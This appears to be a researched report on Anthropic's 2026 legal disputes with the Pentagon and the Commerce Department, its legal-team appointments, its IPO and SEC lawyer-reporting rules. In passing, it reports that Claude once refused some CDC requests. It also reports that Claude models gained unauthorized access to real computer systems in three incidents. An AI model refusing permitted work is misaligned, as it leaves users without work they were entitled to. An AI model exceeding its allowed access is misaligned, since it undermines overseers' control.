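Katsas worried about this, and Lin gave two answers. The danger was not unique to Anthropic, because many software suppliers could hide something in an update. The department also decides when to install a new model, so it had time to investigate first. That left only the department's statement that it did not trust the company, and the only grounds for distrust were questions and public criticism. She noted one incident, in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also assured the department, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to the military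 operation the executive had asked about.

Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition, because Congress wrote it for covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed none. The department's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract.

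The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic. It argued that he could not have meant what he wrote, because he lacked that power. Lin pointed out that he had never withdrawn the statement. Law firms had advised contractors to reconsider their ties to Anthropic, and more than 100 of its business customers had contacted it in alarm. Anthropic estimated that reinstating the measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

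On due process, she relied on a decision that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. The Defense Department had put Hesai on a public list of Chinese military companies. The court held that the government must give notice and a chance to reply before such a listing, unless it can show a particular need to act quickly. Anthropic had received no warning and learned the factual basis for its designation only after suing.

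Anthropic lost outright on its claim that Trump had no legal power to give the order, and it lost some claims against agencies that had taken no final action or no action at all. Lin struck down the section 3252 designation and made the ban on enforcing it permanent. The department may still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. "We are pleased," the company said in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The government had 60 days to appeal, and Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) expected it to fight the ruling.

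### The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation

The victory did not reopen the Pentagon to Anthropic, because the section 4713 designation was still in force (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, 2026). Within a week, the government told the D.C. Circuit that Lin's ruling had no bearing there and that the two designations were distinct actions (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

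On June 4, Anthropic told the court in Washington that it had received the government's decision on reconsidering the designation. Two weeks later it asked the court to combine the case with a second petition, presumably one challenging that decision. The judges agreed and ordered another round of briefs. On August 19, Anthropic's lawyers sent the court a new ruling to consider, very likely the Hesai decision from the day before.

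On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion, and Rao joined it. They held that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude in its systems presented a national security risk of the kind the 2018 act covers, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In their view, weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job, and he had stayed within the act and the Constitution.

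Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the act's definition of a risk. The summary is almost certainly missing a "not", because the argument as written would support the majority.

The two courts ruled on different designations under different definitions, so their decisions do not strictly contradict each other. But they disagree about what an open refusal proves. Lin considered a supplier that publicly announces its limits to be behaving quite unlike a saboteur, while the majority in Washington accepted that the department could treat the same conduct as a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges took the meaning of key terms from a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.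 It is also odd that the court excused the lack of advance notice to Anthropic, because its Hesai decision required such notice for a Chinese company, and the two rulings came within six weeks of each other.

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the panel delayed the effect of its ruling. The delay gave Anthropic little relief because the court had never suspended the designation.

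On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. Leichty was general counsel by then. Anthropic argues in the petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs in support, as Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported.

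Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably agree to rehear the case, though full courts rarely do. Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's judgment both make a rehearing more likely. The petition was still pending on November 20, so Anthropic entered December with the California designation struck down and the Washington one in effect.

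### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second dispute was much shorter. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular item. The department can do this without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before it could export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, which included giving them to any foreign person anywhere, even one of its own employees.

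Export law has long treated some events inside the country as exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a foreign national, the law counts this as an export to the colleague's home country. The letter went further by extending export controls to model access. People who use Claude over the internet send and receive text, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. Commerce had generally treated online access to software as a service, which the export rules did not cover. Mayer Brown called the extension unprecedented and warned that it left cloud companies uncertain about their own position.

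The government cited national security. Its concern was the models' security capabilities, according to *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), an EIN Presswire press release. Two months earlier, officials had been discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos for the country's cyber defense. The two positions are compatible, since a model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for foreign attackers.

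The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, the same day, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported. Anthropic could not cut off foreigners alone, probably because a company that sells online and through business accounts seldom knows its users' nationality.

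Anthropic's public response was mild compared with its statements about the Pentagon. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An is-informed letter offers little of that, because the company that receives one gets no hearing beforehand and the public may never see the evidence.

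Commerce first allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement altogether, including for foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restriction had lasted 18 days. Anthropic said it would restore Fable 5 on July 1, though the older Opus 4.8 would answer instead for some routine tasks, such as coding and debugging, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026). This may have been a safeguard against hacking, since ordinary debugging can look much like a search for security holes.

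The quick end left Anthropic with little reason to ask a judge whether remote access counts as an export. The department can send another letter on the same theory, to Anthropic or to a competitor. A lawyer approving the launch of a strong model now has to plan for losing foreign customers, and possibly all customers, overnight.

### Who did the legal work

Court records do not show Bleich speaking for Anthropic in these disputes. Lin names Amodei and Heck in an account of the negotiations with the Pentagon, and Lutnick addressed his June 30 letter to Tom Brown, the chief compute officer. Michael mentioned reviewing a draft contract with the Pentagon's attorneys. Anthropic's lawyers were presumably reading the same drafts, but they are not identified in the record. Bleich, a former ambassador with decades of courtroom experience, would have been an obvious person to consult. That is reason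 to suspect he was involved, but it is far from evidence that he chose the strategy. Israel, as chief legal officer, outranked him throughout.

Anthropic divided the litigation work between outside lawyers and its own staff. In the D.C. Circuit case, Dunbar and four colleagues at the law firm WilmerHale wrote the briefs. They asked for an emergency stay two days after filing the case, and filed a main brief of nearly 13,000 words two weeks after the court set the schedule. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. Those supporting Anthropic included briefs by 149 former judges and by employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's own staff supplied the sworn evidence in California. The most useful evidence came from Ramasamy, who could explain to a judge what happens to a model after delivery.

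Amodei's public statements were as important as anything the lawyers filed. Lawyers usually advise clients to say little during a tense negotiation, and Michael's memo used the company's words against it. But those words were also the protected speech on which Anthropic won its retaliation claim. If Amodei had refused the terms in private, the company might have avoided the designation, but it would have had a much weaker case before Lin if the department had gone ahead anyway.

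## The August 2026 appointments

### How the news came out

Leichty's promotion became public around August 25, 2026. She, Bleich and Israel all wrote about it on LinkedIn, Bloomberg reported it, and the legal press ran short items such as Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel*. The most detailed account is 杨's *Anthropic加速IPO筹备*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that relays Bloomberg's story. It gives the LinkedIn posts in Chinese translation, so it conveys their content but not their exact wording. It does not say when Leichty formally took over.

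Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced a more senior appointment on its website. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became its first chief global affairs officer on August 4, in charge of policy and relations with governments. Bleich's new job also involves dealing with governments.

Leichty became general counsel just before the two main rulings in the Pentagon dispute. Most of the legal argument in both cases came before her appointment, so neither ruling is evidence of how she does the job. The October petition for a rehearing is the first major filing in the dispute since she took over.

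### Leichty's career

Leichty studied classics at Princeton, graduated in 2011, and finished law school at the University of Virginia in 2014. She then spent a little over three years as an associate at the law firm Morgan, Lewis & Bockius before moving to Google's legal department in February 2018 and to Anthropic in July 2023. These dates come from The Org's *Elena L*, a third-party profile. The Org made mistakes about Israel's education, but Bloomberg's account, as 杨 relays it, lists the same employers for Leichty in the same order. The only difference is that Bloomberg's account puts her time at Google at almost six years, while The Org's dates come to about five years and five months.

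She had therefore practiced law for just under twelve years when Anthropic promoted her, more than eight of them at technology companies. Bleich had litigated for more than 30 years when he took the same job.

Before the promotion, she ran Anthropic's global commercial legal work. Commercial lawyers negotiate a company's contracts with its customers and suppliers. If a bank wants to use Claude to answer customer complaints, its lawyers will ask where Anthropic stores the complaints, whether it trains models on them, and who pays if Claude promises a refund that the bank never approved. They may also ask how much notice they will get before Anthropic retires the model. The commercial team settles these points and writes the standard terms that smaller customers accept without negotiating.

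Some of those terms relate directly to Anthropic's court cases. Since the start of 2024, Anthropic has promised in its business terms to defend customers against copyright claims over their authorized use of Claude. The settlement with the authors left copyright owners free to sue over what Claude writes, and if they sue a customer, Anthropic could have to defend the case. A lawyer who knows the contracts can estimate how much of that risk the company has taken on.

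The two government disputes of 2026 also became contract problems. Customers alarmed by the Pentagon's measures, or who lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, presumably asked whether they could cancel or were owed money. Such questions would normally go to the commercial lawyers, so Leichty probably saw much of both disputes before her promotion, though no source credits her with any specific work on them.

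Israel wrote on LinkedIn that Leichty had won the trust of the legal department and the wider company in three years of leading legal work at Anthropic. Israel and then Bleich led the whole department during those years, although the Chinese version could be read as saying that Leichty did. Leichty wrote that she was honored to take the post and to continue supporting the company's mission with her colleagues.

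### Rob Hester takes over the commercial work

Rob Hester, an associate general counsel in Toronto, took over Leichty's old job and is now in charge of Anthropic's commercial contracts worldwide. He joined Anthropic in 2024 after almost five years at Amazon, according to 杨. Anthropic filled both posts from inside the company.

Leichty came from Google and Hester from Amazon. Both companies own stock in Anthropic and sell it cloud services. Someone who has worked in a large cloud company's legal department knows how it approves contracts and which terms it will give up. But a lawyer still has duties to a former client. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.9, a lawyer who worked on a matter for Amazon could not later act against Amazon in the same matter, or a closely related one, without its written consent. The lawyer also could not use Amazon's confidential information against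 it. Whether this rule has kept Leichty or Hester out of a negotiation depends on what they worked on at their former employers, which is not public.

### The international special envoy

Governments usually send a special envoy abroad for a particular task, while an ambassador lives in one country and handles all matters there. Anthropic has not publicly tied Bleich's role to a task or a region. In his LinkedIn post, Bleich wrote that he would work with governments around the world and called the role his dream job. He argued that the AI policy decisions now being made in capitals on every continent will shape the technology for decades. Law360 described the role as coordinating with international governments, and Legal Business called it a policy role.

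His years as US ambassador to Australia make him an obvious candidate for this work. Ambassadors learn how a foreign ministry makes decisions and which official has to agree first, which is hard to learn in a courtroom. But the title gives him no official standing. He represents a company, so a foreign minister has no more reason to accept his account of US policy than any other executive's.

Bleich reports to Israel, so the envoy is on the legal side of the company. This could make sense because Anthropic both sells to governments and tries to influence their rules, and US law forbids companies to bribe foreign officials to win business. An experienced lawyer is less likely to let a conversation about regulation drift into one about a contract. Israel is also a former State Department lawyer, so Bleich has a manager who knows the subject.

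Bleich's place in the legal department does little to keep his messages confidential, because it does not by itself make them privileged. If he advises Israel on whether a proposed Australian law would apply to Claude, privilege probably protects the advice. But a note on which senators might vote for the law is political advice, and an opponent in a lawsuit could ask for it. His move from general counsel to envoy therefore probably makes less of his writing confidential.

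Little about his work as envoy has become public since August, and almost everything known about the post comes from its announcement. Some of his work may later appear in official records. The European Commission, for example, publishes its senior officials' meetings with companies.

### Cuéllar's appointment

Cuéllar's job is much better documented. Anthropic put him in charge of its policy work, international engagement and relationships with governments worldwide. A company spokesperson told Reuters that he works at the San Francisco headquarters and reports to Daniela Amodei (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). The spokesperson said Anthropic had wanted a consensus builder with wide experience of government and knowledge of AI.

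Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institution, until July 2026. There he co-chaired a task force on nuclear proliferation, a subject that some AI executives study for ideas about controlling their own technology. Before Carnegie, he directed an international studies institute at Stanford. He has also worked in three presidential administrations. In 2025 he helped lead a study of frontier AI that influenced SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic had endorsed.

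Cuéllar's most delicate task is finding common ground with an administration that blacklisted Anthropic and then restricted its exports within a few months. He was a special assistant in Barack Obama's White House, but Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, told Dastin that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" about the administration's positions. Cass is a friend of Cuéllar's, so his comment is more a character reference than a prediction, though it suggests that Cuéllar has friends among conservatives.

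Anthropic appears to have recruited him fairly late. When he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust on January 21, 2026, Anthropic said he would leave Carnegie in July to run a behavioral sciences research center and a scholarship program at Stanford. By August 4 he was joining the company instead. The August announcement still listed him as a Stanford professor, but described him as the research center's former director.

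### A trustee becomes an executive

Cuéllar had been on the Trust for a little over six months when he left to become an executive at Anthropic. He could hardly have held both positions, because trustees may not have a financial stake in the company and it pays its executives.

The move still raises a question about the Trust's independence from Anthropic. The Trust elects a majority of the directors, who oversee the executives. A trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to avoid annoying the people who would offer it. Nothing public suggests that this affected anything Cuéllar did, and he had few chances to do the company favors in six months. But the Trust's value depends on outsiders believing that its members want nothing from Anthropic, and that is harder to believe of the next trustee now that one has joined the executive team. On the other hand, Anthropic gained an executive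 who knows what the trustees worry about.

His departure also reduced the Trust to three people for its five seats: the chair, Neil Buddy Shah; the national security expert Richard Fontaine; and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, who had joined only in July. For about eleven weeks, these three could choose most of the board while the company prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported on October 21 that Stubbs had taken one of the two empty seats. Cuéllar's old seat was still open less than a month before the listing.

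### Who reports to whom

The changes left Israel in place and gave Bleich a different job under the same manager.

| Post | Before August 2026 | After the changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief legal officer | Israel | Israel |
| General counsel | Bleich, reporting to Israel | Leichty, presumably reporting to Israel |
| Head of global commercial legal work | Leichty | Hester |
| International special envoy | Did not exist | Bleich, reporting to Israel |
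| Chief global affairs officer | Did not exist | Cuéllar, reporting to Daniela Amodei |

Bleich reported to Israel as general counsel, according to Bloomberg Law's 2025 report. 杨 is the source for his reporting line as envoy. Leichty's reporting line is inferred from her rank.

The arrangement is odd because Anthropic has two senior people who deal with foreign governments but have different managers. Cuéllar is responsible for government relationships worldwide, which covers everything Bleich said he would do. By Anthropic's description of the jobs, if Bleich meets a minister in Canberra about a planned AI law, Cuéllar decides what position Bleich takes, even though he is not Bleich's manager. Israel and Daniela Amodei would have to settle any disagreement between Cuéllar and Bleich, or pass it to Dario Amodei.

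杨 regards the two jobs as complementary, and may be right. Cuéllar has a policy organization to run and a difficult relationship with Washington to repair, while Bleich no longer manages a department and can travel more. Bleich may also handle the more legal questions, such as how a foreign regulator interprets its own statute, and leave the political ones to Cuéllar, though Anthropic has not published such a division. The press has so far treated Cuéllar as the company's main diplomat. About a month after Bleich became envoy, Pho (2026), in *Who is Tino Cuéllar, the ex-justice Anthropic trusts*, called Cuéllar the company's "global face".

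Other companies divide this work differently. At Microsoft, one executive has long been in charge of both legal matters and government relations, and can resolve disputes between the company's lawyers and lobbyists. Brad Smith became general counsel in 2002 and, as president, went on to oversee a single organization for both. OpenAI keeps the two separate. At the end of 2025, Che Chang was its general counsel and Chris Lehane, a former political strategist, ran global affairs. That December, OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former British chancellor, to work with governments that want their own AI infrastructure.

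Anthropic's structure is close to OpenAI's, with a global affairs chief outside the legal department, but the two companies' envoys differ. Osborne came to OpenAI from politics and finance to do a defined job, while Bleich came from Anthropic's legal department and is still part of it.

### Why Anthropic made the change

No source published so far gives Anthropic's full reasons for wanting a new general counsel after only a year. The LinkedIn posts praise colleagues and describe jobs but give no reason for the change.

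杨 presents the reshuffle as a key step in preparing for the stock market listing. The timing is consistent with that, since the shares began trading less than three months later, and so is the registration filing. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, names the lawyers and staff who receive copies of correspondence about the filing. The four Anthropic employees named include Israel and Leichty but not Bleich. The cover also names seven lawyers from Wilson Sonsini, the firm advising Anthropic on the listing, and three from Freshfields, which presumably acted for the banks.

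That list shows that Leichty worked on the listing but not why she got the post, since a company would normally include its general counsel whoever held the job. Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft with the SEC in June, as Kahn notes, when Bleich was still general counsel. If the company had wanted a listing specialist, it would probably have hired a securities lawyer. Neither 杨 nor The Org mentions securities work in Leichty's career, whereas Bleich had chaired the board of PG&E, a listed company. The listing does help explain the timing. If Bleich was going to change jobs anyway, August was a better time than October, when investors were reading the prospectus.

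Another possibility is that Anthropic wanted a commercial lawyer who already knew the company. Anthropic makes most of its money by selling access to Claude, and its revenue was growing so fast that contracts must have been a large part of the legal department's work. Outside firms can write appeal briefs, as WilmerHale did against the Pentagon, but they cannot easily replace someone who knows what Anthropic has promised its customers. The choice of Hester, another insider with experience at a large technology company, is consistent with this explanation.

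Leichty was previously an associate general counsel, so if Janel Thamkul was still a deputy general counsel in August, Anthropic promoted Leichty over someone with a higher title. But Thamkul's duties also included commercial deals, so choosing Leichty over her does not show that Anthropic was looking for commercial experience in particular.

The main reason to doubt that Anthropic prefers a commercial lawyer as general counsel is that it had hired a litigator from outside a year earlier, and the lawsuits had continued since then. One promotion is also too little evidence of a preference, because the company may have picked the best available person, who happened to be a commercial lawyer. But it seems clear that Anthropic did not think its general counsel had to be a litigator, even with several large cases under way.

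The diplomatic explanation fits Bleich's move better than Leichty's. Within about three weeks, Anthropic created two senior jobs for dealing with governments. It had good reason to, because the Pentagon and the Commerce Department had both acted against it that year, and on July 30 it had disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. Legaltech News' *Anthropic Hires Former CA Supreme Court Justice Tino Cuéllar* (2026) connected Cuéllar's hiring with scrutiny at home and abroad and with the possible listing.

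The export restrictions gave foreign governments a particular reason to want someone to talk to at Anthropic. In June they learned that Washington could send a letter and cut their ministries and companies off from Anthropic's best models the same day. A country deciding whether to rely on Claude for public services will ask what happens if Washington sends another. A former US ambassador could give a credible answer but couldn't guarantee continued access, because Washington would make that decision.

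If the envoy post were part of one planned diplomatic effort, though, Bleich would probably report to Cuéllar. Instead he kept his old manager, which suggests that Israel and Bleich may have worked out the move between themselves. Anthropic may have created the post to keep a valued colleague who no longer wanted to run a department, or to let him leave that job with dignity. Bleich called the new post a dream job, which fits the first explanation but is weak evidence for it, because people usually praise their new jobs.

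The evidence best supports a real expansion of diplomatic work, mostly because Cuéllar's job has a published remit and reports directly to the company's president. The evidence that Bleich's role is part of that expansion is weaker. Whether Anthropic replaces him when he leaves will help show whether the company needs an envoy or created the title for him.

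## The stock market listing and the duties it brought, June to November 2026

### From a confidential draft to the first trade

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft S-1. Companies do this to get the SEC staff's criticism before competitors and reporters can see their finances. The announcement didn't give a price or number of shares, or name the banks that would sell them. Anthropic published it under SEC Rule 135, which lets a company mention a planned offering but not name those banks. The rule limits what a company can say because it may not promote its shares before investors can read a prospectus, the part of the S-1 written for them.

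In-house lawyers do much of the factual work on an S-1. They know which contracts matter, which lawsuits are pending and what the company has promised to whom. They send draft passages to the employees who can confirm them and keep evidence for each claim. They also watch what executives say in public, since an interview promoting the shares too early can delay the offering. The company's outside firm, Wilson Sonsini in this case, usually drafts much of the text and answers the SEC staff's written comments. The banks' law firm, presumably Freshfields, independently reads the contracts and questions managers.

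On October 2, The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) described one of the warnings in the draft S-1, more than three weeks before Anthropic published the S-1 on October 26. According to AllMind AI, companies must make the S-1 and all earlier drafts public at least 15 days before a roadshow, the meetings where executives pitch the shares to large investors. Anthropic opened its roadshow on November 10, the first day this rule allowed.

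The October version of the filing did not include full third-quarter results, and some readers accused Anthropic of hiding them. Mowshowitz rejects the accusation because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier and the company could add the results in an amendment. Anthropic amended the filing at least three times before the listing.

For the roadshow, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). In-house lawyers typically check the roadshow slides against the prospectus so that executives do not make claims in meetings that the filing does not support. The outside firms negotiate the contract under which the banks buy the shares.

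The SEC declared the S-1 effective on November 18, which allowed the sale to go ahead. Anthropic set the price at $83 the same day, above the range, and raised the number of shares to 980 million (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Investors bought despite growing talk of an AI bubble (Ruwitch, 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*). The previous record was SpaceX's $75.0 billion offering in June.

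Trading began on November 19 and the sale closed the next day. Around pricing and closing, in-house lawyers collect officers' written confirmations that the prospectus is still accurate. Outside law firms deliver formal legal opinions and usually give the banks a letter saying the firms have found no reason to think the prospectus is misleading.

| | Roadshow, November 10 | Pricing, November 18 | Closing, November 20 |
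| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares | 825 million | 980 million | 1,127 million |
| Price | $70 to $78 | $83 | $83 |
| Total before fees | $57.8 to $64.4 billion | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion |

The total grew again at closing because the banks used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic received $91.6 billion, and existing stockholders who sold shares received the remaining $2 billion or so. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, separately bought $26.0 billion of nonvoting stock at the same price.

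### Copies, agents and signatures

The cover of Anthropic's S-1 lists Israel and Leichty under "Copies to", which means only that they are sent copies. Dario and Daniela Amodei are the agents for service, who can accept official papers on the company's behalf. Neither role makes a person responsible for what the S-1 contains.

The Securities Act of 1933 requires the company, its chief executive, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer and a majority of its directors to sign a registration statement. Neither the chief legal officer nor the general counsel has to sign. Some companies' lawyers do, either because they are also directors or because an absent signer has given them a power of attorney.

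### Section 11

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue if the S-1 registration statement, on the day it took effect, misstated an important fact or left out one that readers needed to avoid being misled. Anthropic's took effect on November 18. Buyers do not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them, and most do not have to show that they read the document.

Investors can sue the company, everyone who signed the registration statement, every director, the underwriting banks, and experts such as the auditor for the parts they vouched for. The company has almost no defense and is liable for a false statement even if nobody there knew it was false. The others can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the text, which is why the banks pay for their own lawyers. Anthropic's offering had 22 underwriting banks, and each one's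 liability is normally limited to the total price of the shares it underwrote.

The damages depend on how far the shares fall. If a false statement about safety came to light and the shares dropped from $83 to $60, buyers who had held on could claim up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion if the claims covered every share in the offering. The real figure would be lower, because the defendants could subtract any part of the fall they proved had other causes. Even a tenth of $26 billion would exceed the $1.5 billion settlement with the authors.

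Not every stockholder could bring a claim under Section 11. The seven companies in the private sale could not, because Anthropic did not register their shares. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) that people who buy later on the stock exchange must show that their own shares came from the registered offering. This gets much harder once employees and early investors start selling identical older shares.

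Drafting a registration statement does not by itself make a lawyer liable under Section 11. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), a federal court in New York did hold a bowling-alley builder's in-house lawyer liable, but he had joined the board partway through the offering and signed the later amendments without checking them. Nothing public suggests that Israel or Leichty is a director or signed Anthropic's S-1, so Section 11 probably does not apply to either of them.

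### When the SEC's rules for lawyers apply

The SEC's own conduct rules do apply to them. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress ordered the SEC, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, to set minimum standards for lawyers who practice before it. The SEC wrote that it wanted the standards to protect investors and increase their confidence in public companies. It issued them as *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003). Lawyers call them Part 205, after their place in the federal regulations.

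Part 205 applies to lawyers for listed companies and for any company that has filed a registration statement and not withdrawn it, even before the statement takes effect. It therefore applied at Anthropic from October 26 at the latest. The definition does not mention confidential drafts, but the SEC treats them as "submitted" rather than "filed", which suggests that the June draft did not count. If so, Part 205 did not apply during any of Bleich's time as general counsel or Leichty's first two months, although the ordinary professional rules on reporting up did.

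A lawyer who gives securities-law advice on a document that will go to the SEC is practicing before the agency, even without contacting it. Advising on how securities law requires the S-1 to describe a cloud contract counts, but negotiating the contract does not. Israel and Leichty almost certainly practiced before the SEC, given their positions and their inclusion on the S-1's mailing list.

The duty to report starts with "evidence of a material violation". The SEC defines this as credible evidence from which it would be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. A lawyer doesn't need to be sure of a violation, but cannot ignore signs that any careful lawyer would take seriously. This standard is easier to meet than the one in Model Rule 1.13, which requires actual knowledge.

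The violation can be a breach of securities law or a serious breach of fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty and care that directors and officers owe the company. If Anthropic's directors approved a dangerous model without weighing the public benefit at all, a lawyer might have to report it under Part 205 even if the S-1 were accurate.

### From the lawyer to the board

Once a lawyer has such evidence, the procedure has four steps:

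1. The lawyer reports it immediately to the chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the chief executive.
2. The chief legal officer arranges a suitable inquiry. A chief legal officer who finds no violation must tell the lawyer why. Otherwise, the chief legal officer must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond appropriately, and tell the lawyer what it has done.
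3. The lawyer judges the response. If the lawyer reasonably believes that it is appropriate and came in reasonable time, the duty ends there.
4. If not, the lawyer takes the evidence to the board's audit committee, or to another committee of directors who are not employees if there is no audit committee. If the board has neither, the lawyer goes to the full board. The lawyer must also explain to the chief legal officer, the chief executive and those directors why the response was inadequate.

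A lawyer who reasonably thinks that telling the chief legal officer and the chief executive would be futile may start with the audit committee. A company can also set up a special committee of directors in advance to receive these reports, and a lawyer who reports to it does not have to judge what happens next.

An appropriate response usually means either that there was no violation or that the company has fixed the problem. A third option weakens the rule by letting the company, with the consent of the board or a suitable committee, have a lawyer review the evidence. The response counts as appropriate if that lawyer advises that the company has a "colorable defense", meaning one that is at least arguable. A company could therefore satisfy Part 205 without correcting anything, as long as independent directors had agreed to the review and the lawyer who first reported the problem reasonably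 accepted the outcome.

Part 205 also allows, but does not require, the reporting lawyer to report to the SEC without the company's permission. The lawyer must reasonably believe this is necessary to prevent a serious violation likely to cause investors or the company substantial financial harm, to repair such harm if the company used the lawyer's services to cause it, or to stop the company from lying in an SEC investigation. California's confidentiality rules are stricter, but under Part 205 the federal standard prevails where the two conflict, and a state may not discipline a lawyer who followed it in good faith.

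A general counsel who reports suspected wrongdoing can be fired and wait years for compensation, as happened in a California case. Bio-Rad, a maker of laboratory equipment, fired its general counsel, Sanford Wadler, in 2013 after Wadler took suspicions of bribery in China to the audit committee. Wadler sued, and a federal court in San Francisco let the jury hear confidential information because federal law overrode California's confidentiality rules. The jury awarded Wadler about $11 million in 2017, and about $8 million of it survived the appeal.

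The SEC can seek civil penalties from a lawyer who breaks the rules, or bar the lawyer from practicing before it. Investors cannot sue the lawyer under Part 205.

### A misleading safety statement

In an invented example, a lawyer on Leichty's team checks the S-1 on November 5 and finds a sentence stating that Anthropic finishes its safety tests before its engineers start using a new model. Internal records show that engineers used one model for three weeks before its tests ended.

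The lawyer first has to consider whether the error is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Anthropic warns in the same S-1 that a misaligned model used inside the company could damage its own systems, so a reader might well care whether the tests came first, even if the difference is only three weeks. Adding "we believe" would not necessarily stop the sentence from being misleading. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it.

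Under Part 205, the lawyer is a subordinate attorney, meaning one who works under another lawyer's supervision. The lawyer meets the rule's requirements by reporting the problem to Leichty, and the duty then passes to Leichty. If Leichty does not act, the lawyer may go further.

Leichty cannot meet this reporting duty in the same way, because Part 205 does not treat a lawyer who works directly under the chief legal officer as a subordinate attorney. She would have to report evidence of a material violation immediately to Israel, or to both Israel and Dario Amodei, and then decide whether Israel's answer was good enough. The same would be true if she worked under Amodei instead, because no lawyer would then supervise her.

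Israel would have to find out what happened, probably by asking the testing team for its records and Wilson Sonsini for advice. If the sentence was wrong, he would have to press for a correction and tell Leichty when the company had made it. If he found it accurate, he would have to explain why, perhaps by saying that the unfinished tests covered only a feature the engineers had not used. Leichty could reasonably accept this if the records supported it.

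If Israel answered only that nobody outside the company would find out, Leichty would have to go to the audit committee. She could go straight to the committee if she had good reason to think both Israel and Amodei knew the sentence was false and had approved it anyway.

It is less clear what Israel should do if he finds the mistake himself, because under Part 205 other lawyers report to the chief legal officer. He would presumably raise it with Amodei and take it to the audit committee if Amodei refused to correct it.

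If the false sentence were discovered on November 5, Anthropic could amend it, and Section 11 would apply to the corrected text. By November 25, people would have bought 1,127 million shares on the basis of the false version. The lawyers' duties would be the same, but a correction could no longer undo the company's liability and might itself lower the share price. A general counsel therefore has a strong reason to have every safety claim checked before the S-1 takes effect.

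Because Anthropic has separate posts for chief legal officer and general counsel, a second senior lawyer must form her own view of the chief legal officer's response. That is a useful check in principle, but Leichty would be challenging the person who presumably manages her and who publicly praised her when she got the job. If the company fired her for reporting, Part 205 would let her tell the board but would not give her the job back.

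### What Anthropic told investors about danger

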